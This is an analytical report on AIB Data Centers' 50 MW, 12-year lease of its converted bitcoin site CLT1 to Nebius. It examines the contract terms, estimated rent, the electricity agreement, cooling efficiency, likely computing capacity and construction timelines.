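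Nebius postponed the opening of some colocation capacity provided by other companies, including later stages of the New Jersey project, to the first half of 2027, according to ServerNews. Its management said the related customer contracts remained in force. The German report *Bauverzug* (2026) attributed the delay to missing power connections.

Investors had some warning about New Jersey in August, when the investment bank DA Davidson cut its target for Nebius's share price from $250 to $175 because of construction delays at Vineland, as Prior reported in *DA Davidson Slashes Nebius Group* (2026). Two days later Nebius told shareholders that it had delivered all the capacity due to Microsoft by then, including two batches in the previous month. Both accounts can be true, because a project can meet its early deadlines and still fall behind on later ones.

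These delays are direct evidence that a contract date doesn't make leased capacity dependable. Nebius would not necessarily have done better by building everything itself, since its own campuses also need grid connections. It has looked for ways around the wait for those connections, including a partnership with Bloom Energy to install fuel cells that generate electricity on site.

### Many landlords, some of them untested

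Renting from many landlords limits the damage if one fails. Each landlord has its own site, builders and lenders, so work can continue at other sites if one landlord runs out of money or loses a permit. Nebius can also compare the landlords' performance and give more business to the good ones. If CLT1 opened three months late, Nebius's 2027 revenue would barely change. Two months of income from one 25 MW hall, at $20 million a year per megawatt, would be about $83 million, less than 1 percent of the $12 billion to $13 billion Nebius forecasts.

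This protection is weaker when several projects face the same problem. A shortage of transformers or a queue for grid connections can delay otherwise unrelated landlords. Nebius also has to supervise more sites, each with its own design and contract. A group of small landlords may therefore be less reliable than it appears, particularly if Nebius has already promised all their halls to customers.

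AIB's inexperience adds another risk. Nebius has limited its exposure by keeping the lease small and securing a right to terminate over delays, but a refund of its prepayments would not replace the hall. If Nebius abandoned CLT1 in late 2027 and found another landlord with a schedule like AIB's or Mega Or's, it would probably wait until 2029 for the new space.

The length of the lease creates a separate risk, even if AIB builds both halls on time. Nebius's ordinary cloud contracts last one to three years on average, and its contracts with Microsoft and Meta run for five, so it would have to resell the capacity at CLT1 several times during the 12-year lease. If prices fell back to the 2026 base of $12 million per megawatt, rent at the levels AIB cites would still take only about 15 percent of revenue, so an empty hall would cost Nebius far more than that drop in prices.

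## What does each side owe the other under the contract?

AIB owes Nebius two finished halls with 50 MW of IT capacity, and must then supply them with power and cooling for at least 12 years. Nebius owes AIB rent on that capacity, plus a security deposit and a fit-out charge. If AIB delivers late, it may have to credit Nebius with some of the rent, and under certain conditions Nebius may cancel the agreement.

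These terms come mainly from AIB's third-quarter filing and its October investor update, as EconoTimes and Quartr reported them. Neither gives the rent, so the rent figures below are estimates.

### What AIB asked for and what it has confirmed

In its August 2026 presentation, AIB Data Centers described the terms it generally seeks and the terms of the 50 MW lease it was then negotiating for CLT1. It warned that the final terms might differ materially.

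| Term | Confirmed for the Nebius contract | AIB's terms in August |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 50 MW of IT capacity | The same |
| Initial term | 12 years | 10 years |
| Renewal | Two five-year options | The same |
| Yearly rent increase | Not confirmed | 3 percent or consumer-price inflation |
| Prepaid rent | AIB expects prepayments; amount not confirmed | 12 months |
| Security deposit | Nebius has placed it in escrow; amount not confirmed | Yes, with no amount given |
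| Fit-out charge | Nebius has placed it in escrow; amount not confirmed | Not listed |
| Electricity | Not confirmed | Tenant reimburses the cost |
| Other running costs | Not confirmed | Tenant pays some of them |
| Support for the rent | Not confirmed | "Credit-backed" |
| Late delivery | Rent credits; conditional right to terminate and recover prepaid amounts | "Downside-protected terms", with no details |

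The contract almost certainly covers yearly rent increases and electricity, because a landlord would struggle to borrow against a 12-year lease that left them out. But the August terms were AIB's position partway through a negotiation. If the other party was Nebius, AIB was bargaining with a far larger company that could choose another landlord, so AIB may have given up some of what it wanted.

### Twelve years and two options

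A renewal option normally belongs to the tenant, so Nebius could choose to stay at CLT1 for another five years or leave for newer space that was better or cheaper. AIB and its lenders can therefore count on only 12 years of rent.

Including the renewal options could make the contract look much bigger in a headline. If rent rose 3 percent a year throughout, 22 years of rent would total 30.5 times the first year's, more than double the 12-year total. This assumes the same increases would apply after a renewal, but many leases reset the rent to the market rate at that point.

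AIB's 15-year electricity agreement outlasts the initial term of the Nebius contract but not the renewals. If the 15 years start around the end of 2026, when AIB expects the first power under it, the electricity agreement will end about two years into the first renewal period. AIB would need an extension or a new agreement to supply Nebius after that.

### Estimating the rent

Data-center landlords usually quote rent in dollars per kilowatt of IT capacity per month. If rent rises by 3 percent a year, the total over 12 years is:

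total rent = first-year rent × (1.03¹² − 1) ÷ 0.03 = first-year rent × 14.19

If Nebius pays $150 per kilowatt per month in the first year, which is within the range of market rents AIB cites, that year's rent on 50,000 kilowatts would be $90 million. The annual rent would rise to about $125 million in the twelfth year, for a total of about $1.28 billion. If the rent followed inflation instead and inflation averaged 2 percent, the total would be about $1.21 billion.

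One way to estimate a rate is to use AIB's illustrative total of $6.56 billion for four other sites. AIB assumed 12-year contracts with 3 percent yearly increases. Under those terms, the total is 14.19 times the first year's rent, which is therefore about $462 million.

The capacity of the four sites is less certain. In October AIB was promoting 280 MW beyond CLT1, and this was probably the utility power of the same four sites. It includes the 55 MW in Texas, of which only 15 MW was already in service when AIB bought the land, according to secwatch.observer's *AIB Data Centers completes $17.2M Texas data center land acquisition* (2026). If all four sites had CLT1's design PUE of 1.3, 280 MW of utility power would support about 215 MW of IT capacity. The illustrative rent would then be:

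$462 million ÷ 215,000 kilowatts ÷ 12 months = about $179 per kilowatt per month

That illustrates what AIB hopes to charge elsewhere, and Nebius has not agreed to it. If the 280 MW were IT capacity, the same calculation would give only $138.

AIB's comments suggest that the rent at CLT1 is below $179. Quartr reported that AIB expected the rates on its next two or three leases to be 10 to 20 percent higher than at CLT1. If the $179 reflects that increase, Nebius would pay about $149 to $163 in the first year.

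The project's expected return gives another estimate of the rent. AIB put CLT1's cost at about $800 million and its yearly return on that cost at 11 percent or more, based on the average rent over the contract. Eleven percent of $800 million is $88 million a year, or $147 per kilowatt per month. Since this is a 12-year average, the first-year figure would be about $124 with 3 percent annual increases. Developers usually calculate such returns after deducting running costs, in which case the rent would be higher.

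These estimates put the first-year rent at roughly $125 to $165 per kilowatt per month, or $75 million to $99 million for the whole site over the year. The 12-year total would be about $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion.

### How that compares with other leases

Two other leases, both with 3 percent yearly increases, fall near the top of that range. WhiteFiber, another data-center developer, leased 40 MW to the neocloud Nscale for ten years, according to Particle.news' *WhiteFiber Lands 10-Year, 40-MW AI Colocation Deal With Nscale*. Hut 8, which also began as a bitcoin miner, signed an 18-year lease with an unnamed AI developer, according to Faisal's (2026) *Hut 8 Signs 18-Year, $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease*.

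Another comparison is AIB's own 20 MW letter of intent from the spring, which the company valued at more than $400 million over its initial term, according to News Quantified's *BlockchAIn Signs LOI for 20 MW AI Infrastructure Deployment*. The table assumes a ten-year term for AIB's proposal and a PUE of 1.3 for Hut 8's site, which has about 200 MW of utility power.

| Lease or proposal | IT capacity | Initial term | Total value | Estimated first-year rent per kilowatt per month |
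|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteFiber and Nscale | 40 MW | 10 years | $865 million | $157 |
| Hut 8 and an AI developer | About 154 MW | 18 years | $7.2 billion | $167 |
| AIB's letter of intent | 20 MW | Assumed 10 years | Over $400 million | At least $145 |
| AIB's four other sites | About 215 MW | 12 years | $6.56 billion | $179 |

The WhiteFiber figure may be slightly high because the $865 million may include Nscale's installation payments. Hut 8's tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, so Hut 8 should keep more of each dollar of rent than a landlord that covers those costs itself.

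AIB's illustrative rate is higher than the rate in either signed lease, although AIB has much less to offer at most of the four sites. Hut 8's site already has power, for example. AIB may expect rents to keep rising, or it may have based its calculation on more IT capacity than the 215 MW estimated here.

### Why the $6.56 billion is not contracted revenue

EconoTimes reported that none of the four sites had a customer when AIB calculated the $6.56 billion, so the figure was not revenue under contract, which is money a customer has agreed to pay. It includes nothing from Nebius because AIB left out CLT1.

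The total also assumes that AIB secures power for all four sites, finances and builds them, and fills them for 12 years at its chosen rents.

Even if AIB succeeded, the contracts would be worth far less than $6.56 billion, because the company would collect the money over 12 years. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the rent would be worth about $3.6 billion on the day it started. Building 215 MW at CLT1's estimated $16 million per megawatt would cost about $3.4 billion. AIB would still own the buildings after 12 years, but the difference leaves very little room for running costs or delays.

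### Who pays for electricity and upkeep?

One Blockchain, AIB's operating subsidiary, signed the electricity agreement for CLT1 (BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure, 2026). AIB therefore has to pay the utility even if Nebius pays AIB late.

AIB Data Centers gives the site's electricity cost as 7 cents per kWh. At that price, drawing 65 MW all year would cost about $40 million, more than two-fifths of the $90 million rent in the example above. AIB could not make money at CLT1 if it had to cover this from the rent, so Nebius very likely pays for its electricity separately. That would also protect AIB from late bills like the one that hurt its hosting business.

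The two sides could still disagree over who pays for the electricity that cooling uses. If CLT1's PUE were 1.4 instead of 1.3, the site would need another 5 MW at full load, costing about $3 million a year. Nscale pays for this kind of overhead under its lease with WhiteFiber. Other landlords agree to a maximum PUE and pay for any electricity above it, which gives them a reason to run the cooling efficiently.

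AIB seeks what it calls a modified triple-net lease for the remaining costs. In an ordinary triple-net lease, the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance as well as rent. In a modified one, the landlord pays some of these costs, but AIB did not specify which. Maintenance is probably the most important for a liquid-cooled data center, since a landlord that has promised working power and cooling will want its own staff or contractors to maintain the equipment.

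Nebius is unlikely to reimburse electricity costs before it has a hall to use. Until then, AIB would have to pay the utility's minimum monthly charge itself, unless the contract provides otherwise.

### What Nebius pays before the halls open

The fit-out charge and the security deposit that Nebius has placed in escrow have different purposes, and AIB can't treat either as rent.

The fit-out charge appears to pay for work in the "white space", the part of a hall where the tenant's racks stand. It typically includes the final power connections and the pipes that carry coolant to the racks. AIB has contracted for this work alongside the main construction and expects operating cash flow from the project's second or third month, according to Quartr. That is long before any rent could start, so the cash probably comes from the fit-out charge. AIB will have to spend much of it on the fit-out work.

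A security deposit protects the landlord against missed payments or damage. AIB would normally have to return it at the end of the lease if Nebius had met its obligations.

Prepaid rent would be a third payment. EconoTimes reported that AIB expects customer prepayments to cover a meaningful share of CLT1's initial development costs. Twelve months of rent, the amount in the August terms, would be $90 million at $150 per kilowatt per month. Prepayment would give AIB the money sooner without increasing the total, so AIB would later receive no cash rent for a year, or smaller payments for longer. Its lenders will need to know when that period would fall, because AIB would still owe them interest during it.

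The escrow protects both companies, since AIB can't take the money early and Nebius has already handed it over. AIB has reported receiving its first draw, presumably from this account, which would mean it has met at least the first condition for payment.

AIB also told investors that the escrow deposit started a ten-month period for the first hall, according to Quartr. That period would end in about August 2027, but in November AIB was aiming for the fourth quarter. If the ten months are a contractual deadline with no grace period, AIB already expects to miss it. They may only be AIB's construction schedule, in which case the later target would not by itself entitle Nebius to anything.

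### What happens if AIB is late?

AIB's first penalty for lateness would be rent credits, which reduce what the tenant owes once it moves in. Landlords often give one or more free days of rent for each day of delay. At one free day per late day and $150 per kilowatt per month, opening a 25 MW hall two months late would cost AIB $7.5 million in credits. AIB would also wait two months longer for its first rent.

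The credits would cover only about one-eleventh of the roughly $83 million in revenue Nebius could miss in those two months. Nebius might also owe damages to a customer it had promised the capacity to, as it does under its Microsoft contract.

AIB may recover some of the cost from its suppliers. Its main equipment orders include liquidated damages for late delivery, Quartr reported. The parties fix these sums in advance, so AIB would not have to prove its losses. They would help if a transformer arrived late, but not if AIB was waiting for a permit or a loan.

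Nebius may also terminate the agreement and recover prepaid amounts under specified conditions, which EconoTimes did not list. In construction leases, this right often begins on a fixed date some months after the delivery deadline. The date matters to lenders because a tenant that terminates before the halls are finished leaves them with a half-built project and no rent.

Nebius's decision would probably depend on market rents as well as the length of the delay. If rents had risen by the 10 to 20 percent that AIB expects on its next leases, Nebius would have a good reason to wait for a hall at the old rent. If rents had fallen, it could use the delay to leave or negotiate a lower rent. AIB is therefore most likely to lose Nebius when it would struggle to find another tenant at the same rent.

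Recovering the money might be difficult too. AIB had $25.5 million in cash, cash equivalents and restricted cash at the end of September, much less than a year's rent on the site. If it had already spent Nebius's prepayments on construction, it might be unable to repay them. Lenders with a claim on the site would normally be repaid before Nebius. Nebius would be safer if some of its money was still in escrow, or if a bank had guaranteed the refund.

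### What protects AIB if Nebius stops paying?

The security deposit is the only protection AIB has confirmed. Any prepaid rent would also protect AIB until AIB had earned it. A deposit and a year's rent might give AIB enough time to find another tenant, but would cover only a small part of what Nebius owes over 12 years.

A parent-company guarantee could protect much more of the rent. dpa-AFX named Nebius Group N.V., the listed parent, as the company that signed. If the tenant is actually a subsidiary, AIB would need the parent's guarantee to claim against the whole group. The lease AIB was negotiating in August was "credit-backed", which suggests AIB had asked for a guarantee or something similar.

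In the safest data-center bond deals, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), a hyperscaler with an investment-grade credit rating leases a whole campus until the bonds mature, and the hyperscaler or its parent guarantees the rent or the building's residual value. Investors can then consider the bonds about as safe as the tenant. A Nebius guarantee would be worth less, because Nebius depends on continued prepayments and credit.

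Clifford Chance also recommends designing a lease around its eventual financing, so that nobody has to rework it after signing. AIB signed with Nebius before securing project financing, so lenders may ask for changes, perhaps to the termination right, and AIB would need Nebius to agree to them.

A tenant that has always paid on time can suddenly stop paying. Digital Core REIT's *Customer Situation Overview* (2023) describes the bankruptcy of the REIT's second-largest customer, a colocation company that accounted for 22.4 percent of the REIT's annualised rent. The customer had paid its rent through May 2023 and filed for bankruptcy protection in New Jersey on 4 June. It could then choose which leases to keep, and the landlord had to wait for its decision on six data centers. US bankruptcy law also limits a landlord's claim for future rent on a rejected lease to between one and three years'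 worth.

Digital Core REIT still had other customers providing more than three-quarters of its rent. At CLT1, AIB would lose all of it.

If Nebius failed, AIB would keep the halls and their electricity agreement, and for now it could probably find another tenant. It told investors that five or six prospective tenants were looking at capacity at each of its secured sites. But most of the prospects in its August presentation were GPU clouds or similar businesses, which would also be in trouble if Nebius had failed because demand for rented chips collapsed.

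AIB can't count on seizing the chips in the halls either. Nebius has already used installed GPUs as security for one loan, and if it did the same at CLT1, the lender there would probably have the first claim on them.

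## How much power does the site have, and how much computing would it support?

AIB has contracted for just enough electricity to run 50 MW of computers at CLT1, as long as the cooling stays efficient on the hottest days. When it was a bitcoin site, CLT1 drew more power than the first hall will need, but it has never drawn enough for both halls. With Nvidia chips that other companies already use, the two halls would provide about as much computing as 57,000 to 61,000 H100s.

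### Who supplies the electricity, and on what terms?

One Blockchain, AIB's operating subsidiary, signed the 15-year electric service agreement on 27 May 2026. BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure removed the utility's name from the copy it filed, but the agreement replaced an earlier one with the same utility. A colocation directory's profile, *BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure*, identifies that utility as Lockhart Power. The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Tariffs* lists Lockhart as one of four electric companies, along with two Duke companies and Dominion. Lockhart buys wholesale power from another supplier, probably Duke, and AIB blamed that supplier's fuel costs for its large true-up bill in 2026.

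AIB Data Centers pays Lockhart's industrial rate, which state regulators can change, so the 7 cents per kWh it advertises as a "firm electricity cost" is not fixed.

The agreement also requires three payments that do not depend on how much energy the site uses.

| Payment | Amount | When AIB owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum demand charge | $400,000 a month | From 1 October 2026, with half deferred at first |
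| Security deposit | About two months' bills | Proof of any surety bond due before delivery starts |
| Early termination fee | $250,000 | Prepaid by 31 October 2026, then credited against power bills |

A demand charge pays for capacity that the utility keeps ready, while an energy charge pays for the electricity a customer uses. The contract defers half of the minimum charge, with the deferred amount due every 31 December, though AIB's summary of the agreement could be read to mean that this half can wait until the end of 2027. AIB owes $200,000 each month, plus $600,000 on 31 December 2026 and $2.4 million a year later. The total for the 15 months to the end of 2027 is $6 million.

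The deferral would end sooner if the site's demand reached 40,000 kilovolt-amperes, but the first hall alone should not draw that much. The minimum charge will matter little once both halls are busy, because a month at 65 MW would cost about $3.3 million at 7 cents per kWh, more than eight times the minimum.

The size of the deposit depends on how Lockhart classifies One Blockchain. A new customer must cover two months at full operation, or about $6.6 million at 7 cents. Lockhart may ask an existing customer for the total of its two highest consecutive monthly bills from the past year, which would be roughly $2.7 million based on the site's electricity use in early 2026. If Lockhart agrees, AIB can instead provide a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay, leaving more of AIB's cash for construction.

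The termination fee, which reflects the customer's effect on the utility's infrastructure, is less than one month's minimum charge. This suggests that Lockhart is spending little on new equipment for CLT1, which fits AIB's statement that the site needs no significant electrical upgrades.

Lockhart may restrict service if AIB's equipment causes voltage swings that harm other customers, which could affect Nebius's computers. Bitcoin machines draw power steadily, but a large AI training job can make thousands of chips speed up and pause together. AIB or Nebius may need batteries, capacitors or software controls to smooth out the resulting swings in power demand.

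Lockhart may also require AIB to run some or all of its backup generators temporarily, for example during an annual test or while restoring the grid after a failure. Lockhart must give reasonable notice if possible. The computers could keep working, but AIB would need enough fuel and an air permit that allows this use.

### Are 65,000 kilovolt-amperes the same as 65 MW?

The agreement limits the site to 65,000 kilovolt-amperes (kVA), which AIB describes as 65 MW. Kilovolt-amperes measure voltage multiplied by current, while kilowatts measure the power that does useful work or turns into heat. The two are equal only under ideal conditions, because some equipment in an alternating-current system draws current out of step with the voltage or in uneven pulses. That current uses line capacity without delivering a matching amount of power.

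Engineers call the ratio between the two the power factor:

power in kilowatts = kilovolt-amperes × power factor

A capacity of 65,000 kVA delivers 65 MW at a power factor of 1 and 61.75 MW at 0.95. Modern server power supplies usually come close to 1, but motors and lightly loaded equipment can lower the site's average. AIB can install capacitors or electronic filters to correct this.

Utilities set limits in kilovolt-amperes because wires and transformers heat up according to the total current. At 34,500 volts, the contract's limit works out as:

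65,000,000 volt-amperes ÷ (√3 × 34,500 volts) = about 1,088 amperes in each of the three phases

The old limit of 40 MW was equivalent to about 670 amperes at a power factor of 1. More than 1,000 amperes is a heavy load for a distribution line. AIB announced in May that the existing line could carry the full amount, but did not give the line's rating or say whether it had more than one circuit. Lockhart's signature is better evidence that the line is adequate, since an overload could disrupt service to Lockhart's other customers.

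The site's operating history supports part of AIB's claim. AIB Data Centers billed its bitcoin customers for 123 gigawatt-hours in the first half of 2026, including 46 in the second quarter. That leaves 77 gigawatt-hours for the first quarter, an average of about 36 MW. At the design PUE of 1.3, the first 25 MW hall would need 32.5 MW. The existing connection has already carried enough power for one hall, but the additional 25 MW will remain unproven until Nebius starts filling the second hall.

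In its announcement, AIB described the larger supply as "immediately available". In the contract, Lockhart promised only "commercially reasonable efforts" to begin delivery by 15 December 2026, and the agreement itself sets no penalty for a late start. Delivery also can't begin until a 2021 agreement with a company called BPV Power Alpha ends. That agreement was probably the site's previous supply contract, since AIB's old arrangement was due to expire five years after the BPV agreement began. If so, the condition is unlikely to cause a delay.

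### Is a PUE of 1.3 low enough for a South Carolina summer?

AIB's plan leaves no spare electricity. The table shows how much IT capacity 65,000 kVA would support at different power factors and values of PUE, the ratio of the site's total power to the power its computers use.

| PUE at the site's peak | IT capacity at a power factor of 1 | IT capacity at a power factor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 54.2 MW | 51.5 MW |
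| 1.3 | 50.0 MW | 47.5 MW |
| 1.4 | 46.4 MW | 44.1 MW |

To supply 50 MW at a power factor of 0.95, AIB would need a PUE of about 1.24 or lower. Even with a perfect power factor, the site would exceed its limit if the PUE rose above 1.3 while Nebius was using its full capacity.

AIB calls 1.3 a "design spec" but doesn't say whether it is a yearly average or a maximum. A data center that averages 1.3 over the year can go well above that on a hot afternoon, when cooling uses the most power. The site's connection has to be large enough for the peak, so if AIB's figure is an average, 65 MW may not be enough on the hottest days.

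Other converted or newly built AI sites in the region have similar efficiency targets but more spare power. WhiteFiber's campus in Madison, North Carolina, has 40 MW of contracted IT capacity and a target average PUE of 1.3 or better, according to Converge Digest's *WhiteFiber Secures $865M, 40 MW AI Colocation Deal with Nscale*. At a PUE of 1.3, the campus would need 52 MW, but WhiteFiber has a 99 MW agreement with Duke. It can use the other 47 MW to expand or to meet higher cooling demand on hot days.

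Core Scientific planned for a higher ratio when it converted its bitcoin site in Marble, North Carolina. It expected about 70 MW of computing capacity from 100 MW of infrastructure, a ratio of 1.43, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026). Marble's actual PUE may be lower, because planned capacities like these usually include a safety margin. If AIB needed the same ratio at CLT1, its 65 MW would support only about 45 MW of computers.

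Afternoon temperatures around Spartanburg typically reach about 32°C in July and can pass 38°C in a heat wave. In that weather, an air-cooled chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, removes roughly three to four units of heat for each unit of electricity. Removing 50 MW of heat would take about 12 to 17 MW of electricity. Transformers and backup power systems might lose another 3 or 4 MW, which would bring the site to its 65 MW limit or beyond.

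Liquid cooling can avoid most of this load. Nvidia's recent liquid-cooled racks can use water at up to about 45°C, and outdoor fans can cool water to that temperature even in a heat wave. If warm water carried away four-fifths of the heat and chillers handled the rest, cooling might use only 4 or 5 MW. The peak PUE would then be below 1.2, and 65,000 kVA would be enough even at a power factor of 0.95. AIB's plan is therefore realistic with a warm-water system, but doubtful if it relies mainly on chillers.

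Actual demand may also stay below the contracted maximum, because GPUs rarely all run at full power at the same time. But Nebius is renting 50 MW of capacity, and before accepting the halls it would probably want proof that AIB can supply all of it.

Hot weather creates a second problem because homes and offices need more electricity for cooling at the same time. AIB Data Centers warned in August that summer peaks bring higher prices and more curtailments, in which a power customer uses less electricity to help the grid. A bitcoin miner can switch off for an afternoon and lose only that afternoon's earnings. Nebius's customers would expect continuous service, so AIB would have to cover any curtailment with its generators.

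### Could the utility cancel before the first hall opens?

Lockhart can terminate the agreement if One Blockchain "has failed to start accepting power within 180 days" of the initial delivery date. If that date is 15 December 2026, the period ends on 13 June 2027. AIB aims to deliver the first hall in the fourth quarter of 2027, about four to six months after the period ends. Even the August target in AIB's October update, which Quartr summarised, fell after the deadline.

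AIB does not necessarily need a finished hall to comply, because the agreement sets no minimum amount for "accepting power". On a plain reading, a small amount of power for lighting, tools or equipment tests would be enough. The agreement does set a threshold of 40,000 kVA for ending the deferral of the demand charge, which suggests the parties would have specified a minimum for accepting power if they had wanted one.

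Construction power would have the best chance of counting as power taken under this agreement if AIB took it through the main connection. Lockhart must deliver electricity at 34,500 volts to the site's transformers, and AIB must use it at CLT1; construction power could meet both conditions. If the builders used a separate low-voltage connection or their own generators, Lockhart could argue that AIB had not started taking power under the agreement.

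The site briefly returned to bitcoin hosting in September, before the new agreement took effect, and AIB has since begun decommissioning the old facility. AIB would need to keep or replace enough electrical equipment to use the main line by June.

AIB might also get more time because the agreement postpones the initial delivery date if events beyond the parties' control, such as storms, strikes or government orders, prevent either side from delivering or accepting power on that date. A problem that arose in the spring of 2027 might not qualify, because the clause concerns the planned delivery date. A lack of construction money would be especially unlikely to qualify.

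AIB described the agreement in its August quarterly report and mentioned no change to the deadline. EconoTimes also mentioned no change when it covered AIB's October and November updates, but it listed power service among the conditions for delivering the halls on time.

Lockhart has little reason to cancel while AIB is paying for capacity it doesn't use. That could change if another customer wanted the power and offered better terms. Even a small chance of termination matters to lenders, because the halls would be worth much less without electricity. AIB could solve the problem cheaply by getting Lockhart to confirm in writing that construction power counts, or to extend the deadline.

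### How much computing would 50 MW support?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI data centers, measures their computing capacity in H100-equivalents. It adds up the peak speeds of a site's chips in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, and divides the total by the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, about 2,000 trillion operations a second.

Marble is a close comparison for CLT1 because it is also a former bitcoin site in the Carolinas with a neocloud as its tenant. CoreWeave owns the chips, and OpenAI may be the user. Core Scientific announced the conversion in June 2024 and had handed over the full site by May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that its 65 MW of IT power supports 79,000 H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's B200 chips. Scaling that down gives:

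79,000 × 50 ÷ 65 = about 61,000 H100-equivalents

The estimate is slightly lower for the newer B300. Epoch AI's *Meta Aiken* (2026) estimates that a Meta data center in South Carolina has 147,000 H100-equivalents on 129 MW. At that rate, 50 MW would support about 57,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for Nebius's capacity in New Jersey.

Compared with the B200, Nvidia's B300 has more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, which companies increasingly use to run trained models. It draws more power but has little or no extra 8-bit speed, so a measure based on 8-bit speed understates what B300s can do for many of Nebius's customers.

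The number of physical chips would be much smaller. In March 2026, two of Marble's halls had 37 MW and supported about 15,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. That is about 2.5 kW per GPU, including its share of processors, networking and other equipment. At the same rate, CLT1 would hold about 20,000 GPUs.

This count also suggests that 61,000 may be too high. By Nvidia's published speeds, each of those GPUs equals about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, so 20,000 would provide about 50,000 H100-equivalents. The difference could come from rounding, unused power at Marble, or Epoch AI's assumptions about how much electricity each chip needs.

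Older chips each need less power but do less computing with it. Nebius's Kansas City site could hold up to 35,000 GPUs on 40 MW, according to Converge Digest's *Nebius Inks $17.4B Deal with Microsoft for AI Infrastructure*. At the same density, CLT1 would hold about 44,000 GPUs. If Nebius based the Kansas City plan on H100-class chips, as seems likely, CLT1 would provide about 44,000 H100-equivalents.

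Nebius will probably install something newer than the B300, since the first hall is not due until late 2027. Nvidia's announced speed for its next system, Vera Rubin, is 1.2 million trillion 8-bit operations a second per rack, about the same as 600 H100s. If each rack and its supporting equipment drew 200 to 250 kilowatts, 50 MW would power 200 to 250 racks, and the two halls would provide roughly 120,000 to 150,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is much rougher because it relies on advertised speeds and an assumed power draw instead of a working site.

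A shortage of power would reduce all these figures in proportion. With a peak PUE of 1.3 and a power factor of 0.95, CLT1 could run only 47.5 MW of computers at full load. That would cut the B300 estimate by nearly 3,000 H100-equivalents, to about 54,000.

### How CLT1 compares with the largest AI sites

CLT1 would be small beside the largest current AI data center projects, though it would have been substantial a few years ago. Epoch AI tracks 96 of the biggest AI sites, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) lists 76 of them as in operation and 20 as under construction. One of them, Marble, has only 15 MW more IT power than CLT1 would have. Meta's Aiken site has about two and a half times CLT1's planned IT capacity.

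Nebius's own campus in Independence, Missouri, would be far larger. The company has broken ground there, according to the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Nebius breaks ground on gigawatt-scale AI factory in Independence*. If the campus reached its full 1.2 gigawatts with B300s, it would support about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or closer to 1 million if the 1.2 gigawatts also had to cover cooling and losses at a PUE of 1.3.

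Howland (2026), in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, reported that SB Energy was developing a 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio. Its contracted load is 160 times the 65 MW that AIB has secured for CLT1.

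## What must be built, and can it be ready on time?

AIB can keep the land and the power line at CLT1, but it has to build nearly everything else. It aims to hand over the first hall in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the second in the first quarter of 2028. By mid-November 2026 it had ordered the equipment that takes longest to arrive and begun dismantling the old site, but it still needed permits and financing. The most similar conversion took nearly two years, and at that pace CLT1 would not be complete until August 2028.

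### The site as a bitcoin host

CLT1 occupies about 17.6 acres of leased land on Tyger River Industrial Drive, according to Data Center Map's *AIB South Carolina CLT1*. BV Power Alpha opened it as a bitcoin mine in 2022. Transformers lowered the voltage of the incoming power and fed containers full of mining machines. Such containers usually use large fans to blow outside air over the machines.

AIB Data Centers' existing property and equipment was cheap by data-center standards. At the end of June the company had $10.8 million of it on its books before depreciation, including $1.6 million of transformers. The 60 containers it bought in 2025 cost about $39,000 each. AIB's $800 million estimate for the new campus is about 74 times the $10.8 million total.

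The site is small for the new plan. CLT1 would have 3.7 MW of utility power per acre, about twice as much as AIB's Texas site, so AIB will probably have to clear at least some of the containers before it can start building the halls.

It also needs a long-term right to the land. Judging by the rent still due, the ground lease had no more than three months left at the end of June. AIB could renew the lease, but told investors it would most likely buy the property. AIB was still using the site in the autumn, so it has presumably extended the lease or bought the land. A short extension would not be enough for the new project, because Nebius could stay for 22 years and lenders will not want to finance halls on land that AIB might lose.

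### What AI computers need that bitcoin machines did not

A mining machine works alone and exchanges little data with the outside world, so an interruption costs its owner only the lost earnings. A large AI training job runs on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. One failure can stop the whole job, which then has to restart from its last saved copy. Companies that run AI models for their own users also need those models to work at any hour.

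AI computers also need much more power per rack. AIB Data Centers says older data centers typically allowed for 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack, while current AI training systems need from about 40 to well over 100. CLT1 is designed for 150 kilowatts per rack, ten times the top of the older range.

Air can't remove that much heat from a single rack, so liquid has to flow through metal plates attached to the chips. A heat exchanger transfers the heat to a second loop of water, and pumps move that water to coolers outside. The building also needs strong floors, since one of Nvidia's recent liquid-cooled racks weighs about 1.4 tonnes.

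Backup power is another large addition, because a bitcoin mine can run without generators. When the grid fails, batteries keep the computers running until diesel or gas generators start. If AIB backs up the full load with 3 MW generators, each hall would need 11 to cover its 32.5 MW, plus one spare, for a total of 24 across the site.

AIB describes the existing site as having "carrier-neutral connectivity", meaning customers can choose among telecom companies. Nebius will install the much faster network that links its own racks. AIB has to provide routes for that network's cables and enough separate fiber connections to keep the halls online if one is cut.

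### What AIB can reuse

| Part of the site | What the bitcoin host had | What the new halls need | Can AIB reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power line | A 34,500-volt line supplying 40 MW | Up to 65 MW | Yes, according to AIB |
| Transformers | Units feeding the containers | More capacity, with spare units | Perhaps some |
| Buildings | Containers | Two halls with strong floors | No |
| Cooling | Probably fans | Liquid loops, pumps and outdoor coolers | No |
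| Backup power | Little or none | Batteries and generators | No |
| Data connections | Links for mining | Several fast fiber routes | Partly |

When BlockchAIn Digital Infrastructure said in May that the site needed no significant electrical upgrades, it was referring only to the line into the site. AIB still has to install the equipment that distributes power to the racks. In August it named transformers, switchgear (the large switches and circuit breakers that control the supply) and liquid cooling among the critical equipment with long delivery times.

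Reusing the site mainly lets AIB avoid the wait for a grid connection, which can take several years in some parts of the country. It doesn't save much construction work.

### Closing the bitcoin business

AIB switched off the mining machines on 5 June, but its old electricity contract still required it to pay at least $200,000 a month. In mid-August it had no formal plan to abandon the site, and it turned the power back on for about two weeks in September.

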